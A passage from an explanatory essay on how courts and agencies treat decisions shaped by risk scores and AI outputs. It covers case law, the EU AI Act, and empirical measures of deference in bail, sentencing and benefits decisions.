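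In *SCHUFA*, the court in Luxembourg treated a calculation as a decision because of its effect on a borrower, though nobody at SCHUFA had considered whether to lend to her. In *Pintarich*, by contrast, an Australian court held that a letter with a large effect on a taxpayer was not a decision because an officer had not thought about its contents.

### Rules against surrendering discretion

Long before anyone used risk scores, judges in common-law countries such as England and Australia developed rules for when an official's decision is unlawful. The rules apply where legislation gives an official discretion, meaning a power to choose between outcomes in light of the individual case.

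An official may have a policy, but she fetters her discretion if she applies it so rigidly that no fact about the case could change the result. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the government refused a grant to a company that had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, because the cylinders cost about £20 each and the government's policy excluded items under £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, but Lord Reid said the authority had to remain willing to listen to anyone with "something new to say".

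Acting under dictation means letting someone else make a choice that the law gives to you. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the English housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

Unauthorised delegation occurs when a decision-maker hands over the power itself without legal authority to do so. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), a port manager suspended dockers, although the law gave disciplinary powers to a board that had no right to pass them on. Governments usually avoid this problem by passing laws that allow delegation. Some Australian statutes go further and provide for computer programs to make decisions that count as an agency's own. Kerr mentions section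 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example.

A claimant could say that Ruth fetters her discretion, because a policy of approving everything in 20 seconds leaves no room for anything new he has to say. This is probably his best argument under these rules, although the agency would point out that she changes one recommendation a day. Dictation fits less well, because Australia's Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 refers to a discretion exercised "at the direction or behest of another person", and a program isn't a person. The claimant would have to show that a manager told Ruth to follow it. If he argues delegation, the agency will say she still holds the power and signs every decision.

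These rules apply only where an official has discretion. If legislation fixes the amount of a benefit by formula, an official who applies the formula has no discretion to fetter. An internal manual generally can't remove discretion that a statute gives an official, so a claimant needs to know whether the rule that binds the official comes from the legislature or the agency. Winning may also bring a claimant little, because a court normally sends the case back for a new decision, and Ruth could give the same answer after reading the file.

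### A score that may inform a sentence

The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that rated him a high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

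Loomis argued that the use of the scores violated his right to due process, because the company kept its method secret, the scores were based on data about groups, and the tool took account of his sex. The court rejected his appeal but limited how judges may use the tool. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether the community can safely supervise an offender. A judge must explain other factors that "independently support the sentence imposed". Sentencing reports must warn about the tool's limits, including the secrecy of its method and evidence that it might overstate the risk posed by minority offenders.

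Chief Justice Roggensack added in a concurring opinion that judges could consider COMPAS but not rely on it. It is hard to see how an outsider could tell the difference. Loomis's judge later said that he had used the scores to corroborate what he had already found, and would have given the same sentence without them. That may well be true, but a judge who had followed the score could usually find other support in a file containing a serious offence and a criminal record. The requirement to explain makes a judge look for other reasons, which has some value, but it can't show that the judge had those reasons before turning to the score.

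*Loomis* is about sentencing in one state, so it wouldn't bind Ruth. If an American court applied the same reasoning to benefits, she would need to write down grounds other than the score. She has no time, but the agency could have a language model draft them. Her file would then contain independent reasons that no one had weighed.

### Oversight built into the software

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, suppliers must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. They must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires organisations that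 use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

High-risk uses include deciding eligibility for public benefits, marking students, helping judges apply the law, and influencing how people vote. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 6 exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. The program that scores Ruth's claimants therefore could not use the exemption.

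The supplier of Ruth's program might meet Article 14 just by giving her a button for changing the recommendation, a page on error rates, and a warning not to rely on the program too much. Ruth would then know about automation bias but still have only 20 seconds per case. Her agency is more open to a legal challenge under Article 26, since a lawyer could argue that a reviewer without enough time lacks the necessary support. But the Act sets no minimum review time and doesn't require the agency to show that oversight ever changes a result.

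### Where the tests disagree

Changing one fact about Ruth's job at a time shows the differences. In the first version, she has an hour for each file and reads everything, but she is not allowed to change the result. In the second, she keeps her usual 20 seconds and her power to change the result, but a fixed points formula replaces the statistical program. The answers are likely outcomes, since courts have not ruled on these exact facts.

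| Test | An hour per file, no power to change the result | 20 seconds per file, fixed points formula |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 and SCHUFA | Probably automated, because her reading can't affect the result | Much as before, since "automated processing" need not involve AI |
| UK law, on the ICO's draft | Automated, because she lacks authority to alter the result | Unclear, because the formula may count as a rule people set |
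| *Pintarich*, majority | Probably a decision, because she considers each case | Doubtful if she gives the application no thought |
| Fettering | Lawful if legislation fixes the result, but probably not if only a manual does | Unlawful if she has discretion and ignores the merits |
| *Loomis*, by analogy | Fails, because the output determines the result | Could pass if she writes down other grounds |
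| AI Act, Article 14 | Hard to satisfy, because she can't override the output | Does not apply to rules written entirely by people |

The majority's test in *Pintarich* works worst in the version where Ruth has an hour per file. She thinks hard about every claimant and decides nothing, yet she may satisfy the test better than when she has the power to help them. The fixed formula exposes a gap in the AI Act, which doesn't cover it even though it could control Ruth's decisions as completely as any AI. The UK test works well for hurried or powerless officials, but if officials made the decision when they wrote the formula, what Ruth did may never be examined.

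Fettering comes closest to the previous section's definition of displaced authority, because it depends on whether anything about the individual case could have changed the official's mind. But it is hard for a claimant to prove. He has only his own file and refusal, and Ruth can truthfully say that she sometimes disagrees with the program. To show that she would have signed his refusal whatever his letter said, he would need to know how she treats other people's letters, and those records belong to the agency.

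## Influence: how to measure who is deciding

Suppose the agency has to hand over its records, and the claimant learns how Ruth handled every file last year. Each day she signed 200 recommendations and changed about one. He still can't tell whether she agreed with the other 199 or simply signed them.

Many people would be satisfied to learn that a human was involved at all. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) showed 7,651 participants sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Participants thought the algorithm less fair than the human. Human review closed this gap, though not completely in every group, even when the review was cursory. An agency can therefore appear to have people in charge without anyone having checked whether they are.

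### Changing only the output

A machine's output influences a decision if the official would have decided the same case differently had the output been different and everything else the same. Earlier, Y(o, e) stood for the outcome when the output is o and the other evidence is e. Let o be 1 for a high risk score and 0 for a low one, and let Y be 1 if the judge detains the defendant and 0 if she releases him. The influence of the score in one case is then

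Y(1, e) − Y(0, e)

A risk score's influence on a judge's decision to detain a defendant is what she would decide if the score were high minus what she would decide if it were low, counting detention as 1 and release as 0. The difference is 0 if she would do the same thing whatever the score, and 1 if she would detain him only on a high score. (It would be −1 if she distrusted the tool so much that she did the opposite, which is presumably rare.) Nobody can observe both decisions for one defendant, because he has one score and she decides once.

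A judge who never looked at defendants' risk scores would still detain more of the high-scoring group, because the missed hearings that raise a score also worry judges. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring defendants therefore doesn't show how much the score influenced the judge. To separate the score's effect from that of the rest of the file, researchers have to randomly vary what the judge sees.

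In a hypothetical training exercise, a judge reviews 400 old files. A computer has labelled 200 of them "high risk" at random and the rest "low risk". She detains 130 defendants in the first group (65 per cent) and 50 in the second (25 per cent). Random assignment makes the two groups much alike, so the 40-point gap is roughly the effect of the label. If a high-risk label never leads her to release someone she would have detained under a low-risk label, then she would detain about 25 per cent of defendants either way and release about 35 per cent either way, and her decision on the remaining 40 per cent would depend on the label.

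A court can measure a machine's influence by calculating a score for every defendant and hiding a random half of the scores from the judge. This hidden-output trial compares what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, call Dₕ, a judge's decision alone, with Dₕ₊ₘ, her decision with a machine's advice. It measures the effect of having the advice, which is slightly different from the effect of reversing it. A court can't test reversed advice on real defendants, because it would have to give them false scores.

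The overall detention rate is a poor measure of influence in such a trial. If the scores lead a judge to detain 15 people she would have released and to release 15 she would have detained, the rate stays the same although 30 people's outcomes have changed. A more informative measure compares how often her decisions match the scores when she sees them with how often they match when she doesn't.

The trial may also change how the judge behaves. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) includes a model in which a judge responds more to recommendations when she sees them in a larger share of her cases. If real judges behave this way, a trial that hides half the recommendations will underestimate their influence in a court that shows all of them.

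Authority is displaced only if the output influences the judge and no realistic evidence would have led her to depart from it. To test the second condition, researchers have to vary the evidence in the file as well as the output. They could add a hospital record explaining the missed hearings to a random half of the files labelled "high risk". If the judge releases more of those defendants, the score has influenced her but she is still deciding. If neither the record nor other strong evidence changes her decisions, the score has displaced her authority.

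### Why the override rate misleads

Agencies can easily count overrides because their software stores both the recommendation and the final decision. But officials who behave in opposite ways can have the same override rate.

Officials A and B each handle 1,000 cases. A disagrees with the machine in 100 cases, but gives way in 95 of those and overrides it in five. B disagrees with the machine in only five cases and overrides it in all five.

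| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would have decided differently from the machine | 100 | 5 |
| Gave way | 95 | 0 |
| Overrode the machine | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 5 / 1,000 = 0.5% | 5 / 1,000 = 0.5% |
| Deference rate | 95 / 100 = 95% | 0 / 5 = 0% |

The override rate is the share of all cases in which the final decision differs from the output. The deference rate is the share of cases in which someone who would have decided otherwise follows the output. Ruth changes one recommendation in 200, so her override rate is 0.5 per cent, but this doesn't show how often she follows a recommendation when she would have decided otherwise. The low override figure often quoted for Poland's profiling of unemployed people is ambiguous for the same reason.

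A hidden-output trial would separate A from B. Let S be the share of cases in which an official's decision matches an output she has seen, and H the share in which it matches an output she hasn't seen. If seeing an output never pushes her away from a view she already shared with it, then

deference rate = (S − H) / (1 − H)

With the outputs hidden, A would match the machine in 90 per cent of cases instead of 99.5 per cent, which gives (0.995 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.95. B would match it in 99.5 per cent of cases either way, which gives 0.

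But B's result depends on only five disagreements. Someone who gave way 45 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-20 chance of standing firm five times in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The agency would need to check many more of his files before it could call him independent.

It could also ask officials to record a provisional decision before they see the output. This is cheaper than a trial and reveals disagreements directly, but officials may defend a view more stubbornly once they have recorded it, which could make the measured deference rate too low.

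A's high deference rate doesn't mean that she is doing a bad job. If the program was right in 90 of the 95 cases in which she deferred to it, the claimants were better off because she did. The deference rate only measures how often the program prevails when the two disagree. To find out which of them was right, the agency needs evidence about the cases themselves.

### Weight of advice

When a decision is a number, such as a prison term or an amount of money, psychologists often measure how far people move towards the advice:

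weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge first settles on a sentence of 24 months, then sees a recommendation of 36, and finally imposes 33. The weight of advice is (33 − 24) / (36 − 24) = 0.75, meaning that she moved three-quarters of the way to the recommendation. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 24 and 1 if she had adopted 36. The formula is undefined if the recommendation is also 24, because the denominator is then zero.

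An average can hide differences between judges. If ten judges each move halfway from their own view to the advice, the average weight they give it is 0.5. The average is also 0.5 if five judges ignore the advice and five copy it, but then the advice alone decides the case of any defendant whose judge copies it.

Some of the movement may also be unrelated to the advice. If judges who reread the same file without a recommendation go from 24 to 27 months on average, three of the nine extra months in the example could come from rereading. An experiment therefore needs a comparison group that reconsiders without advice, or one that gets the same number from a different source. If the recommendation is on the screen from the start, the judge has no initial figure made without it, so nobody can calculate the weight.

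### What time and written reasons add

Without an experiment, an investigator must rely on the evidence officials leave. The time they spend on a case limits how much of it they can have considered, but doesn't show what decided the outcome. In the Superior Court of Los Angeles, for example, a company that sues someone over a debt can ask for a default judgment if the person never responds, and court staff must check that the company has met the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements. The files they studied averaged 55 pages, which would leave less than five seconds a page. Law students they trained to check the same kinds of files took 14.1 minutes per case.

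The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, although Worledge and colleagues considered the defects in six serious enough to prevent any judgment. No machine had recommended the approvals. Staff apparently accepted what the companies had filed, much as Ruth accepts what her program recommends. If the court had used software, an investigator might have blamed it for approvals that would have happened anyway.

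An official's average time per case can't show whether she notices when the file contradicts the output. A better use of timing data is to check whether she slows down on those cases. If Ruth spends 20 seconds on a claim whose file supports the output and 20 seconds on one where a bank statement disproves the fraud flag, she probably hasn't noticed the bank statement.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that overseers record their reasons for their decisions so that others can audit them. These reasons are most useful if the official writes them before she sees the output, or if they mention information the machine didn't have. If Ruth notes that a letter from a claimant's sister confirmed his stay in hospital, and the program had no access to the letter, she must have read it, but she might have signed the refusal whatever it said. The investigator can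 check this by looking for other cases in which a similar letter changed her decision.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes both forms. A caseworker might suspend a payment because of a fraud flag that the file disproves, or overlook an obvious fraud because the program didn't flag it. An override rate can't detect the second mistake, since she had no flag to override. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), as summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), reviewed studies in aviation, medicine and the military. They explained automation bias by how people divide their attention, and found that people skip checks more often when they have a lot to think about.

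Researchers have usually asked whether people trust machines more than other people. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) ran an experiment in which 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate and could then revise their guess. Everyone saw the same estimate, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others from people. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the supposed algorithm and 0.30 for the supposed people.

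The judge Karin Schwartz (2026), in *The art of judging in the era of AI*, cites these experiments to warn other judges about AI. But the experiments also included professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. If judges are like them, they may be more likely to ignore good advice than to follow it uncritically.

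In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 people recruited online to predict whether defendants would miss a hearing or commit another crime, with or without a risk score. Those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor at judging either its accuracy or their own. The score also raised their predictions of risk more for black defendants than for white ones. Measuring only a score's average influence can therefore miss large differences between groups of defendants.

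*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands that tested for two biases in hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts. To test for automation bias, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared how closely participants followed an algorithm's prediction and an equivalent one from a human expert. They found no evidence that people favoured the algorithm in either the first experiment (605 participants) or the second (904). In the second, they did find selective adherence: participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the human expert.

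Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm in wrongly accusing many parents of childcare benefit fraud. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from that of professional training or a wish to give acceptable answers.

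These experiments found no automation bias, but officials could still be letting software decide. Suppose an official follows 95 per cent of an algorithm's predictions and 95 per cent of a human expert's, whatever is in the file. She shows no preference for machines, but her agency has replaced the expert with software, so the software now settles nearly all her cases. Displaced authority is better measured by comparing what officials decide when the same machine gives them different outputs.

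### Answers from a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026) made that comparison in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions that invite a quick, wrong reply. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give, at random, the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

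In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and answered 45.8 per cent of questions correctly. Another 238 had the chatbot. They answered 71.0 per cent correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half the questions. Because chance determined which answer the chatbot gave, the gap between those last two scores measures its influence directly. On about 40 per cent of questions, changing only the chatbot's answer changed whether the person was right.

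When participants consulted the chatbot, they followed its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. This figure overstates their deference, because the wrong answers were ones people tend to give without help, and many participants would have made the same mistakes alone. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions, or by about 27 points on the 52.8 per cent of questions for which participants opened the chatbot. If they would otherwise have got the usual 45.8 per cent of those questions right, the chatbot led them to the wrong answer on roughly six in ten of the questions they would have answered correctly alone.

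People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77.0 per cent on average against 65.3 per cent for those without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. An official who sincerely says she is sure of her decision may therefore have got that confidence from the machine.

In another experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. They followed wrong answers about as often as those without a limit (72.3 against 74.6 per cent). But when Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were more likely to replace it with another wrong one. An agency that rushed its staff might therefore see as many overrides as before and not notice that more of them were wrong.

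All of this depends on questions with right answers. Many legal decisions don't have one, and Schwartz argues that AI can then do harm without making a mistake. In what she calls "discretion flattening", a polished analysis makes one of several lawful outcomes look inevitable, and the judge never seriously considers the others. Accuracy scores can't detect this, but a counterfactual test can. Researchers could give judges the same file with an analysis that recommends either probation or a short prison term, both lawful. The two analyses would be equally polished, and researchers would measure how often the sentence follows the recommendation. Even this would miss some of the effect if a judge had used the software for years and come to see cases as it presents them. She might reach the same result with the output hidden, so her deference rate would be close to zero.

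### Whether officials behave like volunteers

Critics can reasonably doubt that a volunteer's behaviour reveals much about a judge's. A volunteer who loses nothing by being wrong may accept a chatbot's answer just to finish sooner, while a judge has legal training, answers to an appeal court and knows that someone may go to prison. Some of the evidence supports the critics. The professional forecasters and the Dutch civil servants were less deferential, or less biased in their deference, than lay participants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions in real courts.

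Experiments with language models and people who do such work, or are training for it, have had mixed results. In the most direct one, Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for checking default judgments. It marks each legal requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the passages in the file it relies on. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training, randomly assigned each to work with or without the assistant, and had each review 12 real cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26 per cent faster.

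Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting the requirements on which the assistant was wrong, a student using it followed it, and a student without it was right. They found some over-reliance on most requirements, but students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, a much better result than in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The quotations may have helped, since students could check them in seconds, but the trial had no version without quotations for comparison. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys have four, and nobody knows how many mistakes the students would have caught in that time.

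Nava, which built a chatbot to help caseworkers with questions about public benefits, describes a similar randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions from clients. The chatbot raised their accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, with the largest gains on the hardest questions, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. It must have influenced many of their answers to do this, but we can't tell from the average gain how often they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

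In the largest experiment with professionals, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to one of three groups. The first received an AI assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received the assistant with only general training on technology and law, and the third received only the general training. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved about 6.3 per cent more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and they found little sign that the writing in judgments had got worse.

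These results matter for courts with long backlogs, but they don't show who decided the additional cases. Mehmood and colleagues randomised access to the assistant but didn't vary its answers, so their main results can't show whether a judge would have ruled the other way if JudgeGPT had suggested it. The fall in appeals doesn't show this either, because litigants decide whether to appeal after reading the judgment, and a judgment that follows a machine's suggestion can be just as persuasive as one that doesn't.

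The argument about stakes also has only partial support. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, half were paid for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. Payment and feedback together made people more careful, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The rewards were only twenty cents and a place in a lottery, so a judge deciding on a person's liberty might improve more.

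But a judge has some reasons to defer to the score. If she overrides a high score and the defendant commits a violent crime, newspapers may name her, but nobody will know if she follows the score and detains someone who would have been harmless. She also lacks the immediate feedback the volunteers had. Once she has detained a defendant, she can't learn whether he would have come back for his hearing.

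## Risk scores as the default in bail and sentencing

Court rules can give a judge another reason to follow a risk score by making its recommendation the presumptive default, an outcome that stands unless the decision-maker acts, or gives reasons, to depart from it. Suppose a judge must release a low-risk defendant without requiring payment unless she records a reason for doing otherwise. She has nothing to write if she agrees, but to set bail she has to find a reason, state it and perhaps defend it later.

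A default also shifts blame. If a judge releases a defendant as recommended and he robs someone, she can say that she followed the recommendation. If she released him against a recommendation to detain, the decision looks like hers alone.

A judge can start from a default and still make the decision herself. Criminal courts presume that a defendant is innocent, and a judge who convicts on strong evidence has decided the case. A default displaces her authority only if no evidence she could realistically encounter would lead her to depart from it. That can happen even when she has full legal power to depart, if doing so is burdensome enough.

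### From arrest record to recommendation

In American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. She may release him on his promise to return, or require money before he can leave jail. A pretrial risk assessment estimates the chance that he will miss a hearing or be arrested again if she releases him.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, describes how Kentucky assessed defendants before trial using one fixed checklist from March 2011 to June 2013. An official interviewed the defendant and answered yes-or-no questions about him, such as whether he had missed court before, had another case pending or had a verifiable address. The answers added points, which the state's pretrial agency had weighted using its own past cases. The official converted the total into a risk level, phoned a judge within a day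 of the booking, and told her the level but not the points. She then made her decision in a few minutes.

Before June 2011, the judge heard at most a prediction. A new law, House Bill 463, then added a policy table that turned the risk level into a recommendation:

| Points | Risk level | Recommendation before June 2011 | Recommendation from June 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | None | Release without money bail |
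| 6–13 | Moderate | None | Release without money bail |
| 14–24 | High | None | None |

The cut-off between 13 and 14 did not follow from the statistics. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had released only 32 per cent of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that matching the judges' existing practice would have meant recommending release only for scores below 4. By choosing 14, legislators told judges to release far more people. With the same scores, they could have chosen 2 and told judges to release fewer.

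The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American counties use, has more parts but the same structure. It uses nine factors from a defendant's age and criminal history to produce separate scores for missing court, new crime and new violent crime. A fixed formula called the Decision-Making Framework then combines the scores with other considerations, including the local court system's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). Defendants with identical records can therefore get different recommendations in different counties. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) proposes redesigning both the scores and the recommendation rules to improve overall results, which again requires someone to judge which mistakes are worse.

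### Kentucky's judges drift back

Kentucky had used some kind of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s and made it mandatory in 2011, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied what happened after the mandate. The share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, The Intercept (2020) reports. Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

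Judges had to give a reason for departing from the default, but Albright notes that saying "flight risk" to the official on the phone was enough. They could satisfy that rule without thinking any harder about the defendant, and such a brief reason left little for a reviewer to check.

The drift back is hard to explain because Kentucky stopped using the 2011 checklist in the middle of the period, and much else can change in a state's courts in five years. The law also both required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored, and told them how to act on it. Comparing release rates over time can't separate the effects of these two requirements.

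### A recommendation without new information

Albright separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction by comparing about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the law. High-risk defendants serve as the comparison group because the law recommended nothing for them. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 per cent, with no similar rise in the high-risk group. Judges still required money from more than half of the defendants whose default was release.

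Part of that rise could come from judges hearing risk levels for the first time. Albright therefore compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off, whose predicted risks were nearly the same. After the law, those just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely to be released without money bail. They had already been 6.5 points more likely before the law, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high" and partly because fewer of them had felony convictions. The difference of 6.2 points is an estimate of the recommendation's own effect.

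Albright infers from a similar comparison at the border between low and moderate risk that judges had used risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law. Correcting for the other 20 per cent lowers the estimated effect to between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Only 16 per cent of defendants just above the cut-off were being released without money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 per cent. The main weakness is that Albright has less than three months of cases from before the law, which makes the earlier gap of 6.5 points imprecise.

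People accused of misdemeanours who scored no points provide a simpler check. A judge could see without a checklist that they were low risk, so the label "low" gave her almost no new information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

Albright's explanation is blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge sets money bail when

p_m × c_m > p_d × c_d

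Here p_m is the chance that the defendant misses court or is rearrested if the judge releases him without bail, and c_m is the blame she would then face. p_d is the chance that bail would keep him in jail, and c_d is the harm to her from jailing him. Suppose p_m is 0.2, c_m is 10, p_d is 0.5 and c_d is 3. Her expected harm is 2 if she releases him and 1.5 if she sets bail, so she sets bail. If a recommendation to release him would reduce the blame she faces, lowering c_m to 6, her expected harm from releasing him falls to 1.2 and she lets him go, even though her estimate of the risk he poses hasn't changed.

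Some public episodes fit this account. Albright cites reports that New York judges, during the state's bail reforms, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected in part that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

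But judges may also have followed the Kentucky law because they thought legislators were entitled to set bail policy. That is closer to authority in Raz's sense, and it predicts the same rise in releases among the same defendants as self-protection does. Albright's figures can rule out the theory that judges only learned something new about risk, but they can't distinguish obedience from self-protection. The later drift back may favour obedience. Protection from blame should have lasted as long as the recommendation did, while judges who first complied with a new law could have learned that nobody minded when they stopped. This is conjecture, and the change of checklist makes it hard to test.

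Kentucky judges also overrode the recommendation for moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black, according to an earlier study by Albright, from 2019, described in The Intercept. A default of release can thus widen a racial gap even if the checklist gives similar people the same risk level, because judges choose who loses the benefit of the default. An agency that found these overrides in its records might take them as proof that judges were thinking independently, but a judge can override a recommendation for a bad reason.

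### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia piloted risk assessment in felony sentencing in the late 1990s and adopted it statewide in 2002. The state wanted to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison, so the tool recommended diversion for them, meaning a punishment other than imprisonment. A judge has more to consider in sentencing than in setting bail, since she may want to punish someone for what he did even if he is unlikely to do it again.

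In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to a risk assessment tool. An earlier version of the paper reports that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones. These changes roughly cancelled out, and the published version found no detectable improvement in public safety and no detectable fall in imprisonment.

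Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose 2026 review covers the Virginia research, report that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges would depart from the recommendation. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences, and race was associated with longer sentences for black defendants. Judges may have had aims the tool ignored, such as sparing young offenders, but prejudice could also explain this pattern.

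Virginia's judges also appeared to use the scores less as the years passed, and the influence of the recommendations seems to have weakened over time in Kentucky too. Both trends run counter to the common fear that officials start out sceptical, get used to a system and eventually stop checking it.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

Changes over time can have many causes, so the best evidence on whether a score changes bail decisions comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the PSA, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). Clerks calculated the PSA for every defendant but withheld it from the judge in the comparison group, which is the hidden-output design described in the previous section. Assignment lasted 30 months, from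 2017 to 2019.

The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, Dane County's name for release on a promise to return. (Cash bail doesn't always mean jail, because some defendants pay it.) She could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's interim data, and the rates below follow from their counts:

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
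|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
| Cash bail overall | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

When the judge couldn't see the recommendation, her decision matched it in about 70 per cent of cases, so most of the agreement when she could see it isn't evidence of deference. Showing her the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. By the previous section's formula, she followed the recommendation in about 19 per cent of the cases where she would otherwise have disagreed with it. The sampling error is large, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 6 and 32 per cent.

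When the judge saw a PSA recommendation for cash bail, she still chose a signature bond in nearly half the cases. The PSA is therefore unlikely to have replaced her judgment in bail decisions as a whole. She may have deferred completely on some narrow type of case, which these totals would not show. The recommendations made her stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, so the overall rate of cash bail barely changed.

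Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the judge made fewer mistakes with the PSA. They counted it as a mistake to release someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or to require cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. But nobody knows how a defendant who had to post cash would have behaved if it hadn't been required.

Random assignment gets around this. Suppose each group has the same unknown number of harmless defendants, h. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of them without the PSA and 65 with it, she wrongly demands cash from h − 60 and h − 65 respectively. She therefore makes five fewer of these errors with the PSA, whatever h is. Real groups match only approximately, but the same reasoning lets researchers compare error rates they can't measure separately.

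The judge's error rate did not change significantly when she had the PSA, and following the PSA in every case would have led to more needless cash bail. Her frequent departures from its recommendations therefore do not appear to have been a failure to use good advice. This result may not apply to other tools or judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

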